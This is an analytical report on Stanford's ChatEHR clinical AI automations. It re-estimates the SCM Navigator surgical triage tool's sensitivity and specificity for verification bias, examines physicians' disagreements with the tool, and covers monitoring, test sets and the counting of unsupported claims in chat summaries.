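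Biopsies found cancer in five of 40 people with normal scans, which suggests that about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans have cancer. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan is therefore specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

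This correction is called the Begg and Greenes method, after the statisticians who proposed it in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* describes how the method uses the proportions observed among people who were checked to calculate the expected numbers among those who were not. The calculation below applies it to Stanford's three labels using Wang and colleagues' counts, but they did not publish this result.

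| Tool's label | All cases | "Yes" among verdicts | Estimated "Yes" in all cases | Estimated "No" in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 272/435 = 63% | 894 | 535 |
| Maybe | 153 | 12/52 = 23% | 35 | 118 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 19/590 = 3.2% | 148 | 4,463 |

The estimated sensitivity is (894 + 35) / (894 + 35 + 148), or about 0.86. The estimated specificity is 4,463 / (535 + 118 + 4,463), or about 0.87. (The estimated "Yes" answers add up to 1,077, the same as the number of verdicts, but this is a coincidence.)

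So the tool probably raised fewer false alarms and missed more patients than the published figures suggest. Over about five months, it would have failed to flag about 148 patients a hospitalist would have wanted to see, or roughly one a day.

The predictive values hardly change. They are calculated separately for each answer the tool gives, so it matters little that physicians checked one kind of answer more often than another. For a hospital that wants to use the published results without adjustment, the predictive values of 0.58 and 0.97 are safer than the sensitivity and specificity, though they are still affected by the problems with the physicians' verdicts.

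The reweighting also lowers the estimated share of "Yes" verdicts, from 28% among the patients physicians gave verdicts on to 17% across all 6,193. If physicians were still finding only 55% of eligible patients, as in the earlier test, about 32% of the live list was eligible, which is close to the 30% in the example of the flawless tool.

### How much rests on 19 cases

The correction assumes that, within each label, patients with verdicts resemble those without, which may not hold. Physicians may be more likely to give a verdict when they disagree with the tool, in which case the "Negative" cases with verdicts contain too many misses and the true sensitivity is above 0.86. But physicians may also have given no verdict on some negatives because they never opened the charts, and those charts could contain more missed patients than the ones they read. Wang and colleagues also suggest that enthusiastic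 physicians may have supplied a disproportionate share of the feedback, so that their habits affect the results.

Sensitivity would be about 0.92 if misses were half as common among the 4,021 negatives without verdicts as among the 590 with verdicts, and 0.77 if they were twice as common. Specificity would stay at about 0.87 in both cases.

Specificity would be about 0.77, still above the published 0.74, even if physicians had said "No" to all 1,095 flagged patients on whom they left no verdict. That assumption is far-fetched, since they said "Yes" to 58% of the other flagged patients. The conclusion that the published specificity is too low therefore seems fairly secure, but the corrected sensitivity is much less certain.

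Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the 19 false negatives. Each represents about eight patients in the reweighted total, while each "Affirmative" case with a verdict represents about three. Allowing for sampling chance alone, 19 in 590 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 5%, which would put sensitivity between roughly 0.80 and 0.91. This range is probably too narrow, because the verdicts came from only 14 physicians, and 77 verdicts from one person carry less information than 77 from different people.

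After rereading the charts, the team concluded that in six of the 19 misses the physician had probably answered "Yes" by mistake, for example through a wrong click. Counting those six as correct negatives raises the reweighted sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.90.

Cronin and Vickers show that the correction can be unreliable when there are very few false negatives. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have reduced it to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 false negatives, changing the number to 25 or 40 moved the corrected sensitivity by only three points either way. Stanford had 19 false negatives, which puts it much nearer to the heart-scan study, so its estimate is rough but usable.

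Physicians may also have read the flagged charts properly but only glanced at the others before clicking "No". This would amount to applying a good reference standard to the positives and a poor one to the negatives, which overstates both sensitivity and specificity, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. Reweighting cannot correct this, because it treats every click as equally reliable.

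Wang and colleagues note that they scored the tool against clicks rather than billing records, which would show whom the hospitalists treated. These records would cover every patient, including the 83% without a verdict, and so avoid the uneven checking. But if a hospitalist never opens a "Negative" chart, that patient is billed for hospitalist care only if the surgeons later ask for help, so billing records would miss many of the same patients.

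Cronin and Vickers suggest a better remedy for studies that can be planned in advance, which is to check a random sample of the negatives. In cancer screening, this means doing biopsies on people who have no sign of disease. At Stanford, it would mean having physicians read extra charts with the tool's label hidden. A random sample of 600 negatives would give about the same statistical precision as the present 590 verdicts, without having to assume that the patients who got feedback were typical. At five minutes a chart, the reading would take 50 hours, about as long as hospitalists used to spend on 48 days of manual screening.

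## Surgical triage at Stanford: clinicians' feedback and error analysis

The hospitalists disagreed with SCM Navigator on 222 of the 1,077 cases with a verdict. The tool had flagged 203 of those patients but not the other 19. To find out why they disagreed, Wang and colleagues sorted physicians' typed comments and had physicians reread 49 of the charts.

### The feedback form

On the form, hospitalists indicate whether they expect to co-manage the patient, and they can add a comment only if they answer "No". They learned to use the tool from online modules, handouts and demonstrations by colleagues.

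The model was given a different question, whether the chart met any of the written criteria. A hospitalist could agree that a woman with heart failure met them and still click "No" because she was going to intensive care, or because she was already on the hospitalist's list after an earlier operation. Without a comment, those answers can't be distinguished from a "No" that meant she wasn't ill enough.

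The comment box also opens at the wrong times. It opens when a physician answers "No", but 571 of the 774 "No" answers agreed with a "Negative" label and needed no explanation. When a physician answered "Yes" for a patient labelled "Negative", whom the tool may have missed, no box opened. It would be better to open the box whenever the physician and the tool disagree, and to offer a short menu of reasons for physicians who don't want to type.

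Wang and colleagues sorted the comments on the 203 rejected flags into categories chosen in advance. They do not report how many people did the sorting or how often two readers agreed on a comment's category.

### Why physicians rejected 203 flags

The repairs in this table are suggestions based on the causes that Wang and colleagues report.

| Reason for the "No" | Flags | Repair |
|---|---|---|
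| Patient not complex enough to need a hospitalist | 76 (37%) | Prompt (narrower criteria) or training (a shared threshold) |
| Intensive care planned after surgery | 30 (15%) | Workflow rule |
| Wrong primary service, meaning one that co-management does not cover | 22 (11%) | Workflow rule |
| Patient of an outside physician group, not recorded in the EHR | 11 (5%) | Data feed |
| Operation changed to outpatient on the day | 10 (5%) | Data feed |
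| Not explained in the paper's text | 54 (27%) | Form design (a required reason) |

Four of these reasons, covering 73 flags, have little to do with how ill the patient was. A few scheduling checks could have removed those flags without any change to the model. If they had, and the tool had still flagged everyone the physicians wanted flagged, its positive predictive value would have risen from 0.58 to 0.69 (284/414) and its specificity from 0.74 to 0.83.

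Many of the patients the intensive care rule would affect were having high-risk neurosurgery, after which they go to intensive care as planned. If the rule simply changed their label to "Negative", the tool would no longer flag patients who move to an ordinary ward two days later, when the hospitalists could look after them. Holding the flag until the patient leaves intensive care would avoid this.

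The 54 unexplained flags are more than a quarter of the total, and physicians probably left no comment on many of them. In the interim count from the same pilot, the team attributed 83 of 136 false positives to administrative problems such as outpatients on the list. In the final analysis they attributed only 73 to such problems, so if the final total includes the early cases, some of the 54 probably had administrative causes too.

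The 76 patients whom physicians considered too healthy are harder to deal with. They met at least some of the written criteria, and the prompt limited the model to those criteria. For example, a patient with mild high blood pressure and no other illness is "Affirmative" under criterion 5, but a hospitalist might reasonably see nothing to do for them.

Hospitalists also differ in which patients they want to see. Wang and colleagues suggest that staffing, years of practice and familiarity with particular operations contribute to this, since each hospitalist has a home surgical service. Narrower criteria would suit the stricter physicians but exclude patients their colleagues want to see. The department would have to agree on a threshold before anyone could usefully edit the prompt.

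### Rereading 30 of the rejected flags

Physicians reread 30 charts from the "not complex enough" group. The team picked 15 at random from patients whom the co-management service later saw and 15 from patients it did not see. Reviewers were supposed to rely only on information available at the time of triage.

In six charts from each set, the reviewers concluded that the physician had wrongly said "No" to a patient who clearly met the criteria. Their examples include atrial fibrillation, diabetes that requires insulin, and ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine) treated with a biologic drug. The surgical team later asked for a hospitalist for the six patients in the first set. The six in the second set never got one, and Wang and colleagues do not report their outcomes.

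These 12 charts are the best evidence in the tool's favour. They also weaken the argument that the tool is safe because a physician checks its work, since in these cases physicians removed correct flags. Training might help, as might requiring physicians to give a reason before they can answer "No" for a patient with a condition such as atrial fibrillation.

The share was 40% in both sets, so the best estimate for all 76 patients is also 40%, or about 30 people. This estimate comes from only 30 charts, so the true number could easily be as low as 20 or as high as 45.

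The reviewers thought practice style explained why the service never saw the remaining nine patients. Their illnesses might or might not have flared up, and some surgical teams are comfortable managing such patients alone.

The remaining nine patients whom the service did see are more mixed. The paper's text attributes five to "evolving clinical complexity not apparent at triage", while its supplement attributes the same five to "physician practice style". The first explanation suggests running the tool again after surgery, and the second suggests physicians need to agree on a threshold. The second better fits the one example given, an older patient with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and prediabetes whom the physician chose not to see and who later needed oxygen. The high blood pressure was known at triage and was enough to flag the patient.

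The last four charts received a "No" for reasons other than the patient's health. Hospitalists were already following two of the patients after earlier operations in the same stay, one patient had started under a different service, and one was correctly expected to go to intensive care. All four were still sorted into "not complex enough", so the counts in the table are approximate.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the tool outperformed physicians on the six patients who met the criteria but never saw a hospitalist. That seems fair for those six, but Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, urge caution about generalizing from such findings. In one study they discuss, a language model labelled 100 notes on patients with multiple sclerosis, and in some of its apparent false positives it had found evidence the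 human annotators missed. Barone and colleagues conclude that when there is a disagreement, someone should recheck the original record, and that the disagreement does not by itself show which side was right.

### The 19 patients marked "Negative"

The team reread the charts of all 19 patients whom the tool had labelled "Negative" and a physician had wanted to see.

| Cause | Patients | Repair |
|---|---|---|
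| The criteria left out a relevant condition | 7 | Prompt |
| The patient belonged to an outside physician group | 3 | Form design |
| The physician probably clicked "Yes" by mistake | 3 | Form design |
| A complication arose after triage | 2 | Workflow rule |
| The anesthetist's note was missing or incomplete | 2 | Data feed |
| The model missed a criterion documented in the note | 2 | Model |

Wang and colleagues give only one example of a missing condition, active substance use. Chronic kidney disease, which the printed prompt omits, may be another. Adding conditions is easy, but each addition will also flag some patients whom the physicians don't want flagged.

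The tool was right about the three outside-group patients. It had marked them as belonging to the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, but the hospitalist apparently didn't see the label. Showing the reason for the exclusion next to the "Yes" button would help, and requiring confirmation when a "Yes" contradicts a "Negative" would also catch most stray clicks.

For the two patients whose notes contained little information, the model answered "Negative", as instructed. When the anesthetist's note is short, the software could fetch a second document, such as the latest clinic letter. The two errors by the model itself are the only ones that a better model would clearly fix. A team could also try running the model twice on each chart and showing "Maybe" when the answers differ, although this would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

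One of the patients with complications developed low blood pressure after the operation and needed drugs to raise it. A hospitalist who answered the day before surgery could not have foreseen this, so the "Yes" was presumably entered or changed later. The same goes for the ten operations that became outpatient cases on the day of surgery. In these cases the team scored the tool against information that did not exist when it ran. The form should keep the physician's first answer with a timestamp and store any later change separately. Running the tool again after surgery would help find patients whose condition has changed.

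Wang and colleagues estimate that at least eight of the 19 labels were correct after all. These include six from the outside-group patients and stray clicks, and the two later complications would make eight. That leaves 11 patients whom the tool should have flagged. It missed seven because of the criteria, two because of the notes and two because of the model.

### How much of the error was the model's

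Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements came from gaps in the criteria, hospital workflow or differences between physicians, and few from model errors. A good deal of evidence supports this. Among 49 reread charts, reviewers found two in which the model had misread the note, and neither was among the 30 rejected flags. The model also had no data indicating that an operation would become an outpatient case the next morning, or that a patient belonged to a medical group that nobody had recorded.

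But the often-quoted figure of two in 19, or 11%, includes eight patients whom the tool did not need to flag. Of the 11 it should have flagged, the model's misreading accounts for two, or 18%. With numbers this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly half.

The tool's errors also include those caused by its criteria and inputs, as well as the model's own mistakes. A patient with an untreated drug problem gets no hospitalist whether the model skipped a line in the note or the prompt never mentioned drugs. The department wrote the criteria, chose the two documents and told the model not to use its own judgment. These choices were reasonable, but they are part of the tool, which missed all 11 patients. Barone and colleagues similarly write that errors in criteria and workflow show why one can't assess the system "solely as a text classifier".

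The distinction is still useful to the people who maintain the tool. If most misses come from the criteria, buying a newer model will help little, and they may be able to prevent many of the misses by spending an afternoon revising the prompt.

There are also reasons to doubt the counts. Nobody reread the other 173 charts on which the tool and a physician disagreed, and most of these have only a short comment or none to explain the disagreement. None of Wang and colleagues' categories covers a misreading by the model. If a hospitalist had typed "no diabetes, that's his father", for example, the comment would have fitted none of them. Some such cases could be among the 54 unexplained flags.

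The reviewers also knew both the tool's answer and the physician's before they read a chart from the rejected flags, because the team had selected these charts on the basis that the two disagreed. The distinction between "physician error" and "practice style" is a matter of opinion, and knowing the tool's answer could sway a reviewer either way.

Some of the people involved were close to the project. The Stanford Division of Hospital Medicine's *Moonshot / FIXIT* page describes Jane Wang, the paper's joint first author, as both the project lead and a surgical co-management hospitalist. This overlap probably made the tool better, because the builders knew the work, but it is less helpful when someone has to decide whether the tool or a colleague was wrong. Barone and colleagues recommend that assessors judge decisions using only the information available at the time and, where possible, without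 knowing which answer came from the software. Stanford's reviewers met the first condition. The team could have met the second by mixing these charts with others on which the tool and the physician agreed, and removing both answers.

Including agreed cases would also have removed a bias in the tool's favour. Because the team reread only the disagreements, its corrections could raise the tool's score but not lower it, and any errors that the tool and the physician shared went undetected among the 855 cases on which they agreed.

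The charts support the fairly narrow claim that the model seldom misread a note when someone checked. They give much weaker support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that better criteria could let the tool automate triage instead of assisting with it. Twelve of the 30 rejected flags suggest that physicians also make mistakes, but nobody has looked for patients whom both the physician and the tool missed.

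If the mistaken verdicts go uncorrected into the test set that Shah and colleagues use to check replacement models, a new model that gets those cases right will be marked wrong. Someone needs to reread the disputed cases before adding them to the test set.

### What "zero patient safety events" can mean

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool "was associated with zero patient safety events" after six months. The paper does not define a patient safety event or explain how the team looked for one. The claim might mean that nobody filed an incident report that named the tool, which would be much weaker evidence than searching every patient's record and finding no harm.

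The paper's examples show how much the count of events caused by the tool depends on the definition. One patient labeled "Negative" needed drugs to support their blood pressure after surgery. Another needed oxygen after a physician rejected the tool's flag. The team evidently counted neither event as caused by the tool, which is defensible because the first patient did not qualify for co-management before surgery and the tool had flagged the second. But a different team might have counted the second case as a failure of the whole process.

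Incident reports would capture harm to a missed patient only if someone on the ward linked it to a label from the day before surgery, and most surgeons and nurses there would have no particular reason to look at it.

The physicians' feedback does not fill this gap, because they gave verdicts on only 590 (13%) of the 4,611 patients labelled "Negative". By a common rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If the team had checked all 4,611 patients for harm and found none, the rate would probably be below one in 1,500. If it had checked only the 590 and found none, the rate could be as high as one in 200, or up to 23 harmed patients among the 4,611.

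Even the second calculation is too favorable, because physicians usually give their feedback before the operation. A physician can correctly click "No" and never learn what happened later.

If the 11 real misses among the 590 are typical, the tool wrongly passed over about 86 patients during the pilot. If, for illustration, one in 20 of them had a complication that a hospitalist would have prevented, that would be about four patients in five months, across three surgical departments that handle thousands of operations. With so few cases, it would not be surprising if nobody reported the harm.

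None of this suggests that the tool made care more dangerous. Physicians doing routine triage also missed many eligible patients, so some of the 86 would probably have gone without a hospitalist anyway. The tool may well have prevented more harm than it caused, but incident reports cannot show whether it did, because they do not record what would have happened without it. Barone and colleagues warn that even a careful search that finds no rare harms cannot establish safety. They recommend that researchers decide before the analysis which kinds of deterioration count and how serious each one is.

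Stanford could do this with data it already has. It could count emergency calls to the bedside, unplanned moves to intensive care and late requests for a hospitalist among all 4,611 patients labelled "Negative", then compare the rates with those of similar patients from the year before. Wang and colleagues propose a similar before-and-after study of complications, emergency calls, length of stay and cost. Such a comparison would not depend on physicians' clicks, so the low feedback rate would not affect it. However, other changes between the two years could still distort the results.

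## Monitoring the ChatEHR platform at Stanford

SCM Navigator is one of seven automations that Stanford runs on ChatEHR. Three others also screen patients: for transfer to a lower-acuity unit, for inpatient hospice care and for infections after surgery. The remaining three help prepare organ donor offers for the transplant team, extract key data from orthopedic referrals and help staff review letters of agreement for hospital accounts. ChatEHR also includes a chat window in the EHR, where clinicians can ask any question about a patient's record.

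All these tools reach their language models through one gateway, which Stanford hosts. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the gateway handles authorization and logs every request, whichever company made the model. This gives the team one source of monitoring data for all the tools.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into three kinds: system integrity (whether a tool runs properly), performance (whether its answers are accurate) and impact (whether it benefits clinicians or patients). For each tool, the team writes a plan that lists the metrics, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do, such as modifying the tool or shutting it down. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with limited resources may struggle with the cost,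 and that different parts of a hospital often define success differently.

### Errors, delays and missing data

Every automation logs the duration of each request, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed and any error codes. The team also counts the records processed and the requests that failed or timed out. Shah and colleagues report few errors in more than 7,500 jobs. The infection screen processes the most text, and the surgical co-management screen uses a slower reasoning model, so a delay that is normal for one automation could indicate a fault in another.

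These logs show when a job crashes, but they can miss jobs that run without errors on the wrong data. If a software update broke the query that fetches the anesthetist's note, SCM Navigator would still run. Because its prompt instructs the model to answer no when the chart doesn't support a criterion, it could label patient after patient "Negative" without producing an error code.

To catch such faults, the team periodically fetches the records of some test patients again and compares them with the stored originals. A past record should hardly change, so a missing note points to a problem with retrieval. But this comparison would miss a switch by the anesthetists to a new type of note, because the old patients' records would stay the same. Tracking the daily number of patients with no note, or the share labelled "Negative", would catch both problems.

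### Agreement with clinicians

For performance, the team relies mainly on in-workflow feedback. Shah and colleagues give these figures for the four screening automations:

| Automation | Agreement with clinicians | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospice | 81% positive | Clinicians refer 20% of confirmed patients to inpatient hospice care |
| Surgical co-management | 77.9% positive | The service sees 50% of confirmed patients |
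| Surgical site infection | Target: reviewers confirm 10% of flags | Quality specialists review the flagged charts |
| Transfer to the Sequoia unit | Not available | Case managers avoid about 120 chart reviews a day |

The surgical figure of 77.9% is puzzling. Feedback counts as positive when a clinician agrees that the patient may be, or may become, suitable for a consultation. That seems to measure positive predictive value, which was only 0.58 in the pilot. But 77.9% is much closer to the physicians' overall agreement with the tool, which was 79% and included the patients both had ruled out. If the surgical figure includes those patients and the hospice figure does not, the two aren't comparable.

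The infection screen has a much lower target because its purpose is to miss nothing. In the test by Miranti and colleagues, it found all 146 infections identified by manual review, though with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be about 2%. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) reports that Stanford had started a live pilot by February 2026, in which quality specialists review the patients the model flags. Their reviews will show how many flags are wrong but not which infections the model missed.

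The Sequoia screen has no agreement figure because Stanford built it before the hospital began collecting feedback consistently. The screen, the hospital's first automation, looks for inpatients and emergency patients who could move to a 24-bed unit in Redwood City. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Health Care Launches Innovative AI Tool to Screen Sequoia Patients* (2025) reports that the team first tried rules based on coded data, but these could not identify some of the relevant conditions.

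Stanford data scientist Timothy Keyes says in a conference talk that if clinicians begin to disagree with a tool more often, the team's data scientists look for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write notes, and may adjust the prompt (Keyes (2025), in *Trust but verify*).

This alarm is sensible but slow for a tool that gets little feedback. SCM Navigator received about 50 verdicts a week, and physicians disagreed with 21% of its answers. At that volume, the weekly disagreement rate could range from about 9% to 32% by chance alone. Over four weeks, the range would narrow to roughly 15% to 26%.

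The alarm would be even less useful for detecting a rise in missed patients. Physicians found 19 apparent misses in about five months, or roughly one a week. If that number doubled, the overall disagreement rate would rise by less than two percentage points, well within normal variation. The team should therefore track disagreements on "Negative" patients separately, and over a longer period.

Disagreement could also fall because users check the tool's output less. Shah and colleagues warn that this may happen as people get used to AI, and they recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. If agreement rises while users open fewer charts, the users may simply have become less careful.

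### Whether anyone acts on the output

For the hospice and surgical automations, the action rate is the share of confirmed patients who get the recommended follow-up. The hospice rate is 20%, so if clinicians confirm 81% of the flags, about one flag in six leads to a referral (0.81 × 0.20 = 0.16).

That could be reasonable, because some of the confirmed patients may only become suitable later and some families will prefer other care. It could also mean that clinicians agree with the list but don't act on it. To find out what the tool adds, Stanford would also need to know how many similar patients received referrals before the launch.

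The surgical rate of 50% is more worrying, because a hospitalist had said they expected to co-manage each of these patients. Some presumably went home early or had their operations cancelled, and others went to intensive care. But if the service didn't have enough staff to see the rest, a more accurate model would make little difference. Someone could check this by reading the charts of 50 confirmed patients the service never saw.

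Stanford also estimates the time and money each tool saves. The Sequoia screen saves case managers about four hours a day, or two minutes for each of the 120 charts. In the interview with Stanford Medicine, informatics director Nerissa Ambers said manual review takes clinicians five to 20 minutes, apparently per chart. At that rate, the screen would save 10 to 40 hours a day. Shah and colleagues attribute most of the screen's value to revenue from about 1,700 transfers a year, which they estimate at $2.4 million to $3.3 million, although case managers would have found some of those patients without it.

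The estimate of savings from the chat window assumes that each question saves ten minutes of searching. About 100 people use it each day and ask about three questions each, so the estimated saving is 50 hours a day, or about $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour. Nobody timed the searches, and if checking the answer takes five of those ten minutes, the saving is half as large. Shah and colleagues note that saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for anything else.

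### A test set for each automation

The team keeps a separate test set for each automation. Keyes describes how to build one for a tool that recommends specialist appointments. A clinician reads the same instructions and notes that the model will receive, and says whether they would refer the patient. After a hundred patients, the hospital has a labelled test set that no vendor has trained on, because the records never left the hospital.

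Each entry contains the patient's identifier, the part of the record used, the prompt and the clinicians' label, so the team can run any new model on the same cases and see how its answers differ.

When a vendor updates or withdraws a model, Shah and colleagues use these scores to decide whether to accept the update or switch to another model. Hospitals that train their own statistical models need to do this less often, because those models change only when the hospital changes them.

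Wang and colleagues compared five models for surgical triage. GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 0.71, worse than the physicians' routine decisions. The other four scored between 0.94 and 0.96, and GPT-5, the newest, did no better than the older o3-mini.

GPT-4o mini found only 23% of the eligible surgical patients, but it found all 146 infections in the test by Miranti and colleagues. The two automations had different prompts and thresholds, so the model's success on one task did not predict its performance on the other. This is a good reason to test every automation separately.

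*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for organizing monitoring around capabilities that many tools share. If five tools summarize records, for example, a hospital could check the quality of summaries across all five. One team would monitor the tools centrally, and someone would be accountable for finding the cause when results got worse.

Keyes describes automated reports at Stanford that estimate how often each model makes claims about patients that the record does not support. In the August 2025 report, GPT-4o mini had a much higher rate than the other two models shown, and the team recommended replacing it. A test set with only yes-or-no labels would not have revealed the problem. Before switching the model in any automation, the team would still need to use that automation's test set to check whether the replacement performed as well.

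### When live verdicts enter the test set

Shah and colleagues add clinicians' verdicts from live use to the test sets. This keeps the sets up to date as patients and documentation change, and it costs much less than paying experts to label charts. But the new labels are lower in quality than the original ones. Three reviewers agreed on the labels for the 232 original surgical cases after discussion. If Stanford added all 1,077 verdicts from the pilot, 82% of the labels would come from individual physicians who had seen the tool's answer.

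Mistakes shared by the tool and the physician would count against a better model. Suppose that 20 of the 571 patients whom both ruled out were in fact eligible. The test set would record the old model's answers on those patients as correct, so a better model that found all 20 would lose 1.9 percentage points on the 1,077 cases. The four best models in the original comparison were only two points apart, so errors on this scale could easily lead Stanford to keep the worse model.

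Rereading only the disputed cases would not find these errors.

Flagged patients are also over-represented among the verdicts, so a model's overall accuracy on the enlarged set could differ from its accuracy on an ordinary day's list.

The verdicts are still useful. The team could report separate scores for the original cases and the live verdicts, and record for each label whether the clinician had seen the tool's answer. If a model did better on the original cases but worse on the live verdicts, someone would then read the charts instead of automatically rejecting the model. Every few months, physicians could also label a small random batch of new charts without seeing the tool's answers, to keep the more reliable part of the set current.

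Keyes suggested in his talk that a health system can "kind of require" clinicians to give feedback in return for the tools. In the surgical pilot, where feedback was optional, physicians gave it for 17% of cases.

### Monitoring a chat window with no fixed task

Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on September 9, 2025. By the time Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, 1,075 people had completed the training video and become routine users. The paper reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but this seems to be the number of answers, since an appendix lists 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers.

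A user chooses which parts of the record to load and how far back to go, then types a request. One physician might ask whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy, and another might want a summary of ten years of notes. The team can't label the right answers in advance because it doesn't know what people will ask.

Stanford can still monitor ChatEHR's system integrity in the usual way. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds, but large records can take up to 50. About two-thirds of that time is spent assembling the record, so a faster model would do little to speed up the slowest requests.

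To monitor performance, the team first has to find out what people use the chat window for. In one of its two methods for sorting the logged requests, GPT-4.1 rewrites each request as a short standard phrase, so that "Can you please generate a discharge summary for this patient?" becomes "Generate discharge summaries". Another model converts the phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and an algorithm groups similar ones together. This produced 849 medical tasks. Summaries accounted for 30.3% of requests and looking things up in the record for 27.6%.

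In the second method, GPT-4.1 assigns each request to one of five language tasks, such as question answering or summarization. Clinicians checked 100 requests for each method and agreed with the medical task label 73.5% of the time and the language task label 69.5% of the time. These labels are accurate enough to show which tasks are popular, but many of the requests assigned to a poorly rated task may belong under other tasks.

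The printed instructions for the second method also mislabel an example, giving a request for a discharge summary the number for text classification instead of summarization. If the live version had the same error, GPT-4.1 may have misclassified some requests for summaries. The category also depends on how a request is worded. "Summarize this patient's medical history" counts as summarization, while "What is this patient's medical history?" counts as question answering. These labels affect the error rates below, because the team checked only the answers that this method had labelled as summaries.

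Users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and can explain what was wrong if they give a thumbs down. Only about 5% of users rate answers, which would be roughly 54 people. Two-thirds of their ratings are positive. The five most common medical tasks all score higher than that, from 72.6% for summarizing a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge, so the less common tasks must score lower on average. With so few raters, a handful of them could account for much of the difference between tasks.

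### Counting unsupported claims

Because few users rate the answers, the team also uses a language model to check summaries against the patient's record. The team adapted this method from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025).

VeriFact breaks a summary into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It breaks the patient's other notes into facts in the same way and retrieves those most relevant to each claim. A language model then classifies the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. VeriFact marked the intubation claim as not supported because the nurses had written that the patient was intubated for a procedure.

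To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on up to 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison is uneven because a consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes. A typical clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague.

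The clinicians disagreed mostly about the claims that matter here. Among the claims in these summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement was only 34%. Some drop is inevitable, because this excludes all the claims that everyone accepted. Still, the low agreement means that a count of unsupported claims depends a good deal on who, or what, is judging.

Keyes describes checking claims one at a time, but for their published figures Shah and colleagues split each summary into passages of 500 characters, or about 80 words. For each passage, they retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported every clinically relevant fact in the passage and explained its answer in a sentence or two. They used a second prompt to classify the problems as hallucinations, which have no basis in the record (such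 as a procedure that never took place), or inaccuracies, which contradict it (such as a lab result of 5.0 that the record gives as 3.5).

| | Pilot (July 2025) | After launch (September 9 to December 1, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
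| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | About 50% |

The error rate fell only slightly when the chat window went from about 150 users to more than a thousand, which is mildly reassuring, and the drop could be due to chance or to different requests. After launch, the errors were unevenly spread across summaries. If half the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim, the other half must have averaged about four.

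The 719 summaries came from a 10% sample of conversations. If the sample was typical, the chat window produced about 200 unsupported claims a day.

Reviewers found that most errors in the pilot involved the order of events, confused numbers such as lab results, or actions credited to the wrong person. Some summaries also misstated the overall plan, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A physician could easily overlook these mistakes because each sounds plausible and usually concerns something that is in the record.

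The true rate could be higher or lower than the published one. Under its instructions, the checker marks a fact as unsupported if inferring it requires outside knowledge, so it might count a reasonable inference from a patient's medication as an error. It may also miss the supporting text, because two hundred passages contain about 25,000 tokens, while around two-thirds of requests to the chat window involved more than 120,000.

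However, an explanation of one or two sentences may not list every error in a passage. The method also can't detect omissions, so a summary that leaves out a severe allergy could get a perfect score. Chung and colleagues point out that the method also treats the record as true. If someone copied an old misdiagnosis into the notes, a summary that repeats it passes the check.

Shah and colleagues do not report how often the adapted checker agreed with clinicians, so the figures are more useful for spotting changes from month to month than for measuring how reliable a summary is. The figures also count every error equally. The second prompt is for rating the worst harm a summary could cause, from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but the paper gives no results for this. Those scores would help the team distinguish a note credited to the wrong nurse from a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

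### Approval before launch

Stanford has had a formal process for approving AI tools since 2023, called the Responsible AI Lifecycle. Staff sort proposed tools by risk and assess whether each is fair, useful and reliable. Where applicable, they also carry out an ethics assessment, which covers the benefits and burdens of the tool, its effects on different groups of patients and whether to notify patients about it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*, chief executive David Entwistle says that the hospital starts by asking what it needs to improve. (FURM stands for "fair, useful, reliable models".)

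Two pilots in 2024 showed why each tool needs its own test. In the first, a tool summarized patients' histories before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The pilot covered 29 patients and three physicians, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the second, a tool drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from medications, measurements and other data charted during the shift. Six nurses judged whether the drafts were correct, complete, concise and safe, and only one-eighth of the drafts were usable. Shah and colleagues concluded that the nursing tool needed much better data and prompts. The tool is not among the seven automations now in use.

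The chat window's pilot was longer and grew from 15 users in January 2025 to 150 in June. The team presented its findings to Stanford executives in August and received permission to launch in September. If the findings included the July error rates, the executives approved a tool that produced about 2.5 unsupported claims per summary. The paper mentions no maximum error rate for the chat window, whereas SCM Navigator had a target of 90% agreement.

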